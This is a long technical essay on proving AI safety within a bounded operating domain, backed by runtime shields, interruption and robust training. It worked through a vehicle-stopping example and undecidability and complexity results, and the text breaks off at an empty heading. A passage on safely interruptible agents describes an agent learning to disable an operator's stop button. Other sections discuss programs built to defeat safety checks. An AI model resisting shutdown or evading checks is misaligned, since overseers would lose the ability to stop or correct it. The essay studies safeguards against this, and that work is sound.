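# Proving AI safety within a restricted operating domain, with runtime shields, interruption and robust training

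## The proposal and its four parts

Formal verification means proving, rather than testing, that a system meets a mathematical statement of what it should do. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). But nobody has a practical way to prove that a capable AI system behaves safely on every input it might receive. One response is to prove safety only within a stated operating domain, which is the set of inputs, conditions and actions that the safety claim covers. In transport, this is called an operational design domain.

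The proposal's other three parts, a runtime shield, interruption and robust training, have to deal with whatever the proof leaves out. While the system runs, the shield checks each action it proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation. If the shield fails, a person or a separate device interrupts the system by stopping or overriding it from outside. Before any of this, the developers train the system to tolerate conditions somewhat different from those in its training data.

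Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use a calculation to argue against relying on testing alone. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the best prediction is roughly an even chance of another n hours without failure. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures to about one per billion hours, so showing this by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Aircraft meet the standard because engineers understand the design and can explain why it works, and they use tests as further evidence. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and engineers can find few such explanations in its inner workings.

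A proof covering every input would settle whether a system is safe, but such a proof is not available in general. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no checkable set of rules can certify all safe programs. Results like this concern the worst case, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues against general guarantees, concedes that they do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. A proof about a small enough domain may therefore still be possible.

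### A vehicle that has to stop

A small example, constructed for illustration, will serve throughout. A delivery vehicle drives at speed v towards an obstacle that stands still. It takes a reaction time t to start braking and then slows at a constant rate b. During the reaction time it covers a distance vt. Braking takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). To stop in time the vehicle therefore needs a gap of at least

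vt + v²/(2b).

With v = 10 m/s, t = 0.1 s and b = 5 m/s², reaction takes 1 m and braking takes 10 m, so the gap is 11 m. The operating domain is a speed of at most 10 m/s on a dry floor.

Even in this toy case, a test drive at 7 m/s gives information about that one speed, while the algebra covers infinitely many approaches. The gap required by the formula grows with v, so 11 m is enough at 10 m/s and at every lower speed.

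Researchers have proved conditions of this kind for more realistic machines. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with physical motion. Their robot drives along curves and may accelerate, at a rate A, during the time ε that can pass before its next control decision. To avoid a stationary obstacle it must keep a distance greater than

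v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With A set to zero and ε set to the reaction time t, this formula becomes the vehicle's, except that Mitsch and colleagues require strictly more than the stopping distance. They do so because their robot must never touch the obstacle, whereas a vehicle with exactly 11 m to stop comes to rest against it.

The algebra is correct, but the distance it gives is safe only if the assumptions about braking and the obstacle hold. On a wet floor, braking might fall to 2.5 m/s². The vehicle would then need 21 m to stop, and if it reacted at 11 m, it would reach the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The obstacle might also be a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s. The person would cover 3.15 m in the 2.1 s the vehicle takes to react and stop, so the gap would have to be 3.15 m longer. Mitsch and colleagues prove a separate theorem for moving obstacles, which needs a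 known upper limit on their speed.

### What the terms mean

Seshia and colleagues describe a verifier as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be proved. The verifier returns yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a particular run in which the property fails. The textbook notation for a yes is E, M ⊨ P, "environment E and system M satisfy property P". *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that the E is there to make the assumptions about the environment explicit.

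The property is the specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe behaviour. For the vehicle, it could be that the vehicle never reaches the obstacle while still moving. This is easy to write because it concerns the vehicle as a whole. Seshia and colleagues recommend writing specifications at this level, since nobody knows how to write an exact one for a component such as the one that distinguishes people from other objects in a camera image.

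The environment model is the mathematical description of the environment on which a proof or a shield relies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls it a world model. The vehicle's world model contains the braking rate, the reaction time and the assumption that obstacles stand still. Without a world model, a verifier can establish which outputs follow from which inputs, but not whether those outputs cause harm. The paper also gives a simple way to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof over n steps meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the vehicle takes ten steps a second, an hour's driving is 36,000 steps and the lower bound is about 96%.

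A certificate is a checkable proof that a system meets its specification on a stated domain. Pérez-Acle defines it as a finite object that can be checked by a procedure that always halts, though the search for one may never end. Whoever relies on the certificate can therefore check it without trusting whoever found it. However, the checker does not compare the world model with the world. Mitsch and colleagues call their proof a "correctness certificate" but say in the same discussion that formal verification cannot show whether the model is realistic.

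*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) defines three further terms, which describe verifiers for AI systems. Soundness means that the verifier never certifies a system that violates the specification. Completeness means that it certifies every system that meets the specification. Tractability means that it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system, so that the running time does not grow too quickly for larger networks. Any one of these is easy to achieve. A verifier that rejects everything is sound and fast, and one that approves everything is complete and fast, but neither is useful. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties over an unrestricted domain, and that restricting the domain gives up completeness over all inputs in exchange for certificates that are sound and tractable to compute. Agarwal judges that ensuring the chosen domain covers the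 inputs of real use is harder than running the verification.

When it does not, the problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or verification and those the system meets in use. The wet floor is an example, because a certificate for dry floors does not extend to wet ones. Robust training, in full distributionally robust training, addresses this gap. Developers choose an ambiguity set, a collection of data distributions that the system might plausibly face, and train the system to minimize the average loss under the worst distribution in the set.

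### Four different guarantees

Some of these guarantees hold for every case and others only on average. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) distinguishes a verifier, whose guarantee is exact on a defined operating domain, from a trained classifier, whose guarantee is a probability of being right on data like its training data. Both need fresh validation when the domain changes, but within the domain only the verifier's guarantee covers every case. A vehicle that stops in time on 999 of 1,000 approaches has an excellent average but still crashes once, and a proof that it always stops in time would rule out that crash.

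| Part | Question | Form of guarantee | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof on the operating domain | Does the system meet the specification on all inputs in the domain? | For every case in the domain | The specification captures the harm, the world model is right, and the system stays in the domain |
| Runtime shield | Could the action proposed now lead to a violation? | For every action, relative to the shield's world model | The model leaves out nothing dangerous that the environment can do, and a safe alternative action still exists |
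| Interruption | Can an operator stop the system, or will it learn to prevent that? | For some learning algorithms, a proof that they do not learn to prevent or seek interruption; no bound on harm | Somebody notices the trouble in time, and stopping is itself safe |
| Distributionally robust training | How badly can performance fall when conditions shift? | On average, under the worst distribution in the ambiguity set | The real conditions fall within the ambiguity set |

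The entry for shields follows *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), in which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield in advance from the specification and a simplified model of the environment. The model has to be conservative, because the shield must act while a safe way out remains. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. When the shield overrules the main system, a simple fallback takes over, such as braking or handing control to a person. In the delivery vehicle, the shield could be a few lines of code that compare the measured gap with vt + v²/(2b) and brake when the gap gets close to that distance. With b set to 5, the shield would brake too late on a wet floor, where the true braking rate is lower, and the proof fails there for the same reason. The proof and the shield are separate safeguards against a badly trained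 driving policy, but not against a wrong braking rate unless they use different world models.

Measuring the gap is also difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather put simple, well-understood guards around an AI system than try to show that the AI itself can be trusted. They accept that the guards often can't be that simple. For example, a guard on a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles, which also requires machine learning.

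Interruption fits the table least well. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) consider an operator who presses a red button to halt a harmful sequence of actions. An agent that expects reward from finishing the sequence may eventually learn to disable the button. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards, does not have this problem, and that a related algorithm, Sarsa, can easily be modified to avoid it. Their proofs cover the agent's incentives but not whether the operator presses the button soon enough, and at 10 m/s with 11 m to go it is doubtful that any person would.

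### Where the parts came from

The idea of a simple backup controller comes from control engineering. In the Simplex technique, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex, error-prone module runs the system, and a simple, formally verified one can take over. Seshia and colleagues brought the idea to AI in 2016. They doubted that anyone could build a system such as a self-driving car to be correct by design, and concluded that proof at design time must be combined with checking and recovery at run time. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields for reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. They took the concept from earlier work by Bloem and others on enforcing safety properties in running systems. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues combined a world model, a specification and a verifier under the name guaranteed safe AI, with much more general systems in view. *Adaptive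 Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes what was by then a family of methods that override an agent's action whenever they cannot prove it safe against a model of the environment.

The four parts come from separate literatures, and researchers combined them only later. Proof comes from formal methods, backup control from control engineering, and robust training from statistics and optimisation. Work on interruption grew out of concern about agents that resist correction. Alshiekh and colleagues described even the two fields closest to their own work, safety in reinforcement learning and safety in formal methods, as "mostly isolated" from each other.

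Later designs combine some of these parts. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a self-driving car that meets a full specification in listed scenarios, monitors whether it is still in its operational design domain, and hands over to a backup system with a smaller core specification if it is not. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) built and tested a system that combines proof with a shield. A large model interprets images and instructions, and a small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the final action from that interpretation and from safety sensor data such as distance readings. A verifier identifies in advance the input regions where the small network is safe, and the shield steps in only outside those regions. With the shield in place, Corsi and colleagues recorded no safety violations in their three robot domains. However, their certificate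 guarantees only that, with a stated probability, at most a stated fraction of the certified region is unsafe.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list restricting the AI's functions and adding a safe backup channel among the ways to bring an AI system within ordinary safety engineering. But they expect this approach to work only for a rather small class of automated systems with some machine learning added, not for systems that learn and act on their own in open surroundings.

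## Why safety cannot be proved for every input

There is no practical general method for proving safety on every input. No algorithm can correctly decide whether every program that can run without limit is safe. For neural networks that compute their answer in a fixed number of steps, such an algorithm exists, but it can take far too long. Restricting the operating domain helps with both problems, though less directly than one might expect.

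### Programs that may never stop

The halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s, is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D stops, and stops if H predicts that D loops. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

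Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on the text of its code, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never drives into an obstacle" is such a property, but "has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not, because it depends on the text.

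*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI and proves it by reduction, showing that anyone who could decide the property could also decide halting. In the delivery vehicle's case, for any program M and input i, we can write a control program that runs M on i while the vehicle stays parked, then drives the vehicle into the obstacle if M ever stops. This control program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A verifier that was always right about control programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such verifier can exist.

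The general proof works the same way. Let Z be a program that runs forever and does nothing. If Z lacks the property in question, we choose a program G that has it, and build a new program that runs M on i and then behaves like G. The new program has the property exactly when M stops on i. If Z has the property, we choose a G that lacks it, and the new program lacks the property exactly when M stops on i.

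Even a short, readable program can be hard to prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so every feasible test run looks safe.

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) cites results showing that transformers, the networks behind language models, can simulate any program if they can write out unlimited intermediate steps or calculate with unlimited precision. Real computers can do neither. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and its safety is decidable in principle. But Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker would still need about as much memory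 as the programs it checks and, for some programs, on the order of 2ᵐ steps, which is infeasible even when m is only a few hundred.

### Networks that always finish

Rice's theorem does not apply to a network that turns a sensor reading into a steering command in a fixed number of operations, because such a network always stops. It is still hard to verify because there are so many cases to check. Most verification research concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum x and outputs max(0, x). As long as each unit stays either on (positive) or off (zero), the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or over a billion for 30 units.

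In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, proved that deciding whether any input in a given region leads a ReLU network to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no verifier can answer the question for all ReLU networks in polynomial time.

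A simplified construction shows why verifying a network is hard. Deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a set of clauses such as "x or y or not z" is a standard NP-complete problem. It can be encoded in a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the unit max(0, z − x − y) outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true, so adding up one such unit per clause gives the number of false clauses. For each variable, a further output x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, which excludes fractional inputs. The clauses can all be satisfied exactly when some input makes every output zero, so a fast verifier could also solve the NP-complete problem quickly.

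*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identified flaws in the original proof of this result but did not dispute the result itself. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

In the puzzle construction, every input lies between 0 and 1, so verification is hard even on a bounded domain. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it stays hard on any set of inputs that contains an open set, however small. Their networks have no constant terms, so halving the input halves the output. One can therefore scale any violating input towards zero until it lies inside a given small ball, then shift the network so that the ball lies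 in the chosen domain. They conclude that the intractability is "an intrinsic property of the ReLU layer itself". Restricting each pixel of a camera image to a small range often makes verification easier in practice, because fewer units switch on or off within that range, but it does not improve the worst case.

Networks with fewer inputs and layers are easier to verify. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a verifier can check a network exactly by going through each of its linear regions. For ℓ layers and d inputs, this takes time of roughly n^O((ℓ−1)d), where n reflects the number of units. If ℓ and d are fixed, the time is polynomial in n. The paper shows that this brute-force search is essentially optimal under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption. A controller that receives only speed and distance is therefore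 much easier to verify than one that receives thousands of pixels, which is a reason to leave the final decision to a small network, as Corsi and colleagues do.

Repetition makes matters worse. The vehicle's controller acts ten times a second, and each action changes what it senses next. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study networks with four inputs and at most four units in each layer, whose output becomes their next input. For a single pass, verification is NP-complete, because even such narrow networks can have many layers. For repeated passes, the difficulty depends on the time limit:

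- If the input spells out the limit as a tally, one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the input gives the limit in binary, a short number can stand for billions of steps, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, whether or not P equals NP.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable, because the repeated network can simulate any program.

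The simulation stores the program's memory in the digits of two numbers, so it needs exact arithmetic with unlimited precision, which a controller with 32-bit numbers cannot provide. In practice, the problem for such a controller is that verification takes more computation as the number of steps grows. Bournez and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by restricting how the system behaves over time or which parameters it may have.

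### Would a small error rate help?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verifying safety remains hard even if, as is usual in engineering, a small error rate is allowed. The proof turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy that acts safely on an input if the formula is true for that input, and unsafely otherwise. The policy's error rate is zero if the formula is always true, and at least 2⁻ᵐ if not, because at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs is then unsafe. A verifier that could determine whether the error rate is below some threshold smaller than 2⁻ᵐ could therefore decide whether a formula is always true, a problem as hard as the NP-complete ones.

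The proof is sound, but it supports less than Yao concludes from it. Yao claims that a tolerance of one in a billion lies in the intractable range "for any sufficiently complex system". This is backwards, because the proof covers only tolerances below about 2⁻ᵐ, which shrinks as m grows. That limit is about one in a billion at m = 30, but about 10⁻³⁰ at m = 100, which is lower than any regulator asks for. If three billion random tests produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a billion, whatever m is. That is a lot of testing, and it gives information only about inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, but the work required does not grow exponentially with the size of the input.

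Yao also claims that safe networks have measure zero among all networks, so training would almost never find one. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with a network's weights, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε. But if any network has a margin greater than ε, then by continuity all networks with sufficiently similar weights are safe too, so safe networks have positive measure. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the chosen safety threshold, which fits a positive measure better than it fits the theorem.

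Yao ends with three options for developers: limit what AI systems can do, accept risks that nobody can rule out, or find approaches that do not depend on verifying behaviour. Proving safety only within an operating domain is a mild form of the first option, since it restricts where developers rely on the system without necessarily making it less capable.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal's trilemma, which combines several of these difficulties, is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable over an unrestricted domain. The computational part of the argument follows from the results above, because a sound and complete verifier must solve an NP-hard problem, or an undecidable one if the system can simulate any program.

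Another part of the reason is statistical. A verifier that finishes in polynomial time can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with a threshold classifier, comparing thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06. Suppose, for example, that a classifier should flag every input between 0 and 1 and may miss at most 5% of them. A version that flags inputs above 0.04 misses 4% and passes, while one that flags inputs above 0.06 misses 6% and fails. Both give the same results on any test input outside the range from 0.04 to 0.06.

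More tests narrow the gap in coverage, but no finite number closes it. Agarwal's lower bound on the gap after n tests is 1/(2(n + 1)). On the interval from 0 to 1, n tests cut the interval into n + 1 pieces, and at least one piece has a length of 1/(n + 1) or more, so its midpoint is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) from every test. After 99 tests, some input is still at least 0.005 away from anything tested.

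This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads the network's weights. The threshold classifier's only parameter is its cut-off, and anyone who reads the cut-off knows what the classifier does on every input. The March 2026 version of Agarwal's paper counts "finitely many weight statistics" among the limited evidence available to a verifier. But a network has only finitely many weights, and together they determine its output on every input. A verifier can read them all quickly, but working out what they imply takes time, which brings back the computational obstacle.

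Restricting the domain is not enough to make verification tractable in general. The March version claims that bounded verification is sound and runs in polynomial time "for fixed-size networks". But tractability concerns how the running time grows with the size of the network, so a result for fixed-size networks does not establish it. The revised version of May 2026 states that verification is NP-complete on bounded domains too. The verifier must therefore also be allowed to give up completeness within the domain, by answering "don't know" about some networks that are safe.

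Interval bounds make this trade. The method passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value, which is fast and sound but overestimates the range of possible outputs. Agarwal tried it on a small network with two inputs and 32 units. The bounds certified the network on 49% of the safe region and failed from 64% onwards. (These are the squares of 0.7 and 0.8, as one would expect if a square box grew in steps of a tenth of its full side.)

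The failure to certify boxes from 64% onwards may partly reflect errors in the network rather than the incompleteness of the verification method. The network gave the right answer on only 95% of a grid of test points. If any of its errors lay in the part of the safe region that the bounds failed to certify, the property was false there, and no sound verifier could have certified it. Classifiers tend to make their errors near the edge of a region, which is where the larger boxes reach. An exact check could distinguish between the two explanations with little computation. If the 32 units form a single layer, they divide the plane with 32 lines, which gives at most 529 linear regions to examine.

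The May revision also improved the paper by adding the threshold classifier and the experiment, and by using completeness in place of generality, a property that combines completeness with coverage of the whole unbounded domain. The March version also contains a third argument, that two networks can give identical outputs on every input and still differ in alignment because of their internal structure. This contradicts the main theorem's assumption that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The evidence cited for the argument includes game-playing agents that behaved well in training but pursued the wrong goal in new levels. Such agents differ from well-aligned ones on some inputs, and a proof over those inputs would detect the difference. For a specification about behaviour, like the vehicle's, internal structure matters only through its effect on outputs.

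### Building from parts that halt

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier for arbitrary programs, but Melo and colleagues conclude that developers can still build systems that are provably safe. Developers can start from a finite set of components with proven properties and combine them only by operations that preserve those properties. This gives an infinite family of systems, each with a proof that follows from how it was built.

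Melo and colleagues want every system to halt, among other things. If a network always halts and its input has L bits, a verifier can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. For a controller with a 16-bit speed and a 16-bit distance, that is 4.3 billion inputs, which take about 72 minutes at a million checks a second. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, too many for any computer to check. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check outputs as the system produces them. A judge function works like a shield and replaces any unacceptable output with a default. The result is safe whatever the network does, if the judge is right, but they admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

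Putting a network in a loop can undo the guarantee. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give language models as an example in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper. A model might never produce the marker that ends its text, so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. But if an agent calls the model repeatedly, the outer loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose a global step counter, and note that it makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned.

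The vehicle's controller can be proved safe by induction even if it never halts. Suppose that the gap is at least the stopping distance at the start of the first control cycle, and that in each cycle the controller accelerates only if this will still be true at the start of the next. Then it is true at the start of every cycle. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the proof concerns one controller and does not require a method that works for all of them.

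### One certificate, one structure

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting a system to finite, halting machines only moves the problem. The reply relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which states that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and it could describe one particular computer and its surroundings. The proof represents the run of a program as a finite grid of times and memory cells. The statement "this program does not stop" is true in all such grids exactly when the program runs forever, so an algorithm that could list all the true statements could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

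An exhaustive search can determine whether a safety property holds for one fixed structure, but the resulting certificate covers only that structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this is not enough for a general AI system, particularly one that can rewrite itself into a structure nobody has checked. Even the fixed case can be PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP. Gumbau Mezquita compares it to chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions, a finite number but far too many to search. The same reasoning leads to a trilemma like Agarwal's without relying on the limits of testing.

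The point about single certificates matters to anyone who changes a system after verifying it, but it does not rule out proofs that cover many structures. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can handle every statement, but particular statements can still be proved. For example, the stopping distance vt + v²/(2b) is correct for every speed and every positive braking rate, so one short proof covers infinitely many vehicles. The PSPACE result also assumes that alignment specifications need a very expressive logic with unrestricted recursion. "The vehicle never reaches the obstacle while still moving" does not need such a logic, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that some specifications are tractable.

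### What a finite rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle's theorem of November 2026 is about a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Its rulebook must back every permission and every refusal with a certificate. If the rule is "never perform the forbidden action", the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens. It cannot confirm every case of compliance, because a program that has complied so far might still break the rule at a later step. For the rules "do not let the published output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", a rulebook can confirm neither all violations nor all cases of compliance.

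A longer rulebook does not solve the problem, because every sound rulebook leaves out some safe program. For any sound rulebook, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The rulebook cannot certify this program, since a certificate would make it unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program never performs the forbidden action and is safe. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's checking procedure, so each extension of the rulebook leaves out a new program of about the same size.

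Time limits help in principle, because if programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in a sandbox for T steps and see what it does. Analyzing the code instead cannot always give a correct answer much faster. A program can run the gatekeeper's check on itself and then do the opposite of what the check predicts, so any check that always finishes well within the limit must sometimes abstain or be wrong.

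Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. But every check that stopped short of the time limit failed against a program written to defeat it. Random programs are a poor guide to what a capable AI system would write. Yao argues that strong optimisers look for the rare cases that a check misses. If that is right, the result for programs written to defeat the checks is more relevant than the result for random ones.

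The gatekeeper can still be useful without judging every program correctly. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and excludes every program it must refuse, and it may admit or refuse the remaining safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet its obligations exactly when such a list exists. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only the programs it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones.

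Many harmless programs can be rejected. The simplest rule admits a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. In tests on small finite models, this rule accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. An operating domain involves the same compromise for inputs. It can exclude many situations the system would have handled safely, as long as it includes those the system has to handle.

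## Defining the operating domain and detecting departures from it

Developers can narrow a safety claim by limiting the inputs it covers, the environmental conditions, the actions the system may take, or how long the claim holds. Real domains usually combine these limits, but it helps to consider them separately because they make different statements provable and some are much easier to enforce than others.

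### What each limit makes provable

A limit on inputs gives a verifier a definite set to check. For the delivery vehicle, the set might contain every speed from 0 to 10 m/s and every measured gap from 0 to 50 m. A proof over this set establishes which command the controller gives for each pair of readings, and a simple range check catches any reading outside it. But the proof does not establish that the readings are accurate. If a dirty sensor reports a gap of 20 m when the obstacle is 8 m away, the input is inside the domain and the vehicle can still crash. Camera images are harder to limit this way because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a corridor with a person in it.

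Limiting the environmental conditions makes it possible to prove claims about outcomes, such as that a vehicle will never hit an obstacle, but the system may be unable to tell whether those conditions hold. For example, the vehicle's measured speed and distance to an obstacle are the same on a wet floor as on a dry one until it brakes.

Limits on actions are the easiest to enforce, because developers control what the system can do. Suppose the motor cannot drive the vehicle faster than 5 m/s. It then needs 3 m to stop on a dry floor and 5.5 m on a wet one, so a gap of 11 m is more than enough on both. The proof now covers more environments than before, but deliveries are slower. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) applies the idea to software, recommending fixed rules in ordinary code for AI agents that do one kind of commercial task. Simple rules could enforce many of the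 requirements in existing benchmarks without making the agents less useful. Most of the benchmarks, however, contain no requirement precise enough to verify.

Limiting the period that a proof covers means it requires less computation and gives errors in the world model less time to accumulate. With the error rate of one in a million per step used earlier, the lower bound on safety stays above 99% for about 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes of driving, but falls to 96% over an hour. However, a check over a short period can miss a crash that is already unavoidable. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, 10.5 m from the obstacle, will not hit it within the next second, so it passes a one-second check even though it needs 11 m to stop. Developers can prevent this by also requiring that the vehicle still have room to stop when the period ends.

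### Writing the domain down

In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich puts defining the domain at the start of safety engineering. Before designing anything, engineers state where the system will operate, list what could go wrong there and decide how much risk is acceptable. In his example of a lorry on a freeway, one scenario is that another vehicle cuts in from the left, which could lead to a collision or push the lorry off the road. The acceptable risk is one death in 10⁸ hours.

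For road vehicles, the usual definition comes from the standards body SAE International. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, quote it as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A domain for the delivery vehicle could be much shorter:

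| Condition | Limit | How the vehicle could notice a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 10 m/s | Wheel sensor |
| Reaction time | At most 0.1 s | Timer in the control software |
| Obstacles | Standing still | The gap shrinks faster than the vehicle's own speed explains |
| Floor | Dry enough to brake at 5 m/s² | Moisture sensor |

Aircraft need longer, machine-readable descriptions. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) describe a tool under development at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Engineers first model the operating conditions and their constraints and dependencies. For example, they might specify that snow occurs only at low temperatures. The tool then exports the model in ASAM OpenODD, a format designed for cars that Torens and Gupta are adapting to aviation. The engineers use the exported description to generate test scenarios inside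 the domain and along its edges, with a simulator supplying rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. They also plan to build a monitor that checks the same conditions in flight.

Writing down a domain does not ensure that the training data covers it. Dietterich contrasts safety engineering with the common practice in machine learning of gathering data from as many sources as possible, often data collected for another purpose. If the system then operates in a thinly covered part of the domain, its errors there can be arbitrarily large. One remedy is to search for cases where the system fails. Dietterich cites a 2023 method, AdvSim, that takes recorded traffic and changes how nearby vehicles move to induce mistakes in a driving system. Collisions rose by 376%, and retraining on the new cases brought the collision rate down to 17.7%. Both figures are far worse than normal driving would produce,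 since the method looks for hard cases, but the cases were ordinary traffic that any reasonable description of the domain would include.

### Micro-domains

Bloomfield and Rushby reverse the usual order and choose domains to suit the safety equipment. They want a conventionally engineered backup guard that does not rely on AI, but a single guard for all driving would have to be crude and would brake too often. They therefore suggest several guards, each for a narrow set of circumstances that they call a micro-domain. In dense traffic, forward-looking radar with emergency braking may be enough. On a highway, the guard needs to detect hazards further ahead, perhaps with cameras and image processing without machine learning, and can respond by adjusting speed.

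This arrangement needs another device that recognizes the current micro-domain and selects the matching guard. That device must be trustworthy, since choosing the wrong guard could be worse than having only one. Bloomfield and Rushby think the task may be simple enough to do without AI. They also point out that designers can change the system's job to make a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track so that it does not have to recognize pedestrians.

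### How a domain can fail

A domain fails if its description is wrong, if the system leaves it without anybody noticing, or if people deliberately use the system outside it. The delivery vehicle's developers might assume that it brakes at 5 m/s² when worn tyres limit it to 4. A pipe might leak onto the floor overnight, or a manager who is short of vehicles might send the vehicle into the yard. A monitor for wet floors would help with the leak, but it would not reveal the worn tyres or stop the manager, who already knows that the yard is outside the domain.

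### Measuring the conditions directly

The most dependable way to detect a departure is to measure the condition directly. If a vehicle's wheel speed is 10 m/s and the gap to an obstacle is shrinking at 11.5 m/s, the obstacle is approaching at 1.5 m/s and the proof for stationary obstacles no longer applies. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check whether it does.

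Some conditions are harder to measure in time. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² works equally well on wet and dry floors, so it does not show whether the vehicle can brake at 5 m/s². Only hard braking would show this, and by then the vehicle already depends on being able to stop at that rate.

Dietterich recommends placing margins around known hazards and fitting sensors that detect when the system enters a margin, so that engineers learn from near misses before anyone is hurt. But sensors can overlook a near miss. For example, if a car must keep 2 m away from pedestrians and a pedestrian keeps that distance only by jumping out of the way, the car records no violation. Dietterich suggests using causal models to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still, which is so far a research proposal. More generally, direct measurement works only for conditions that somebody thought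 to list.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

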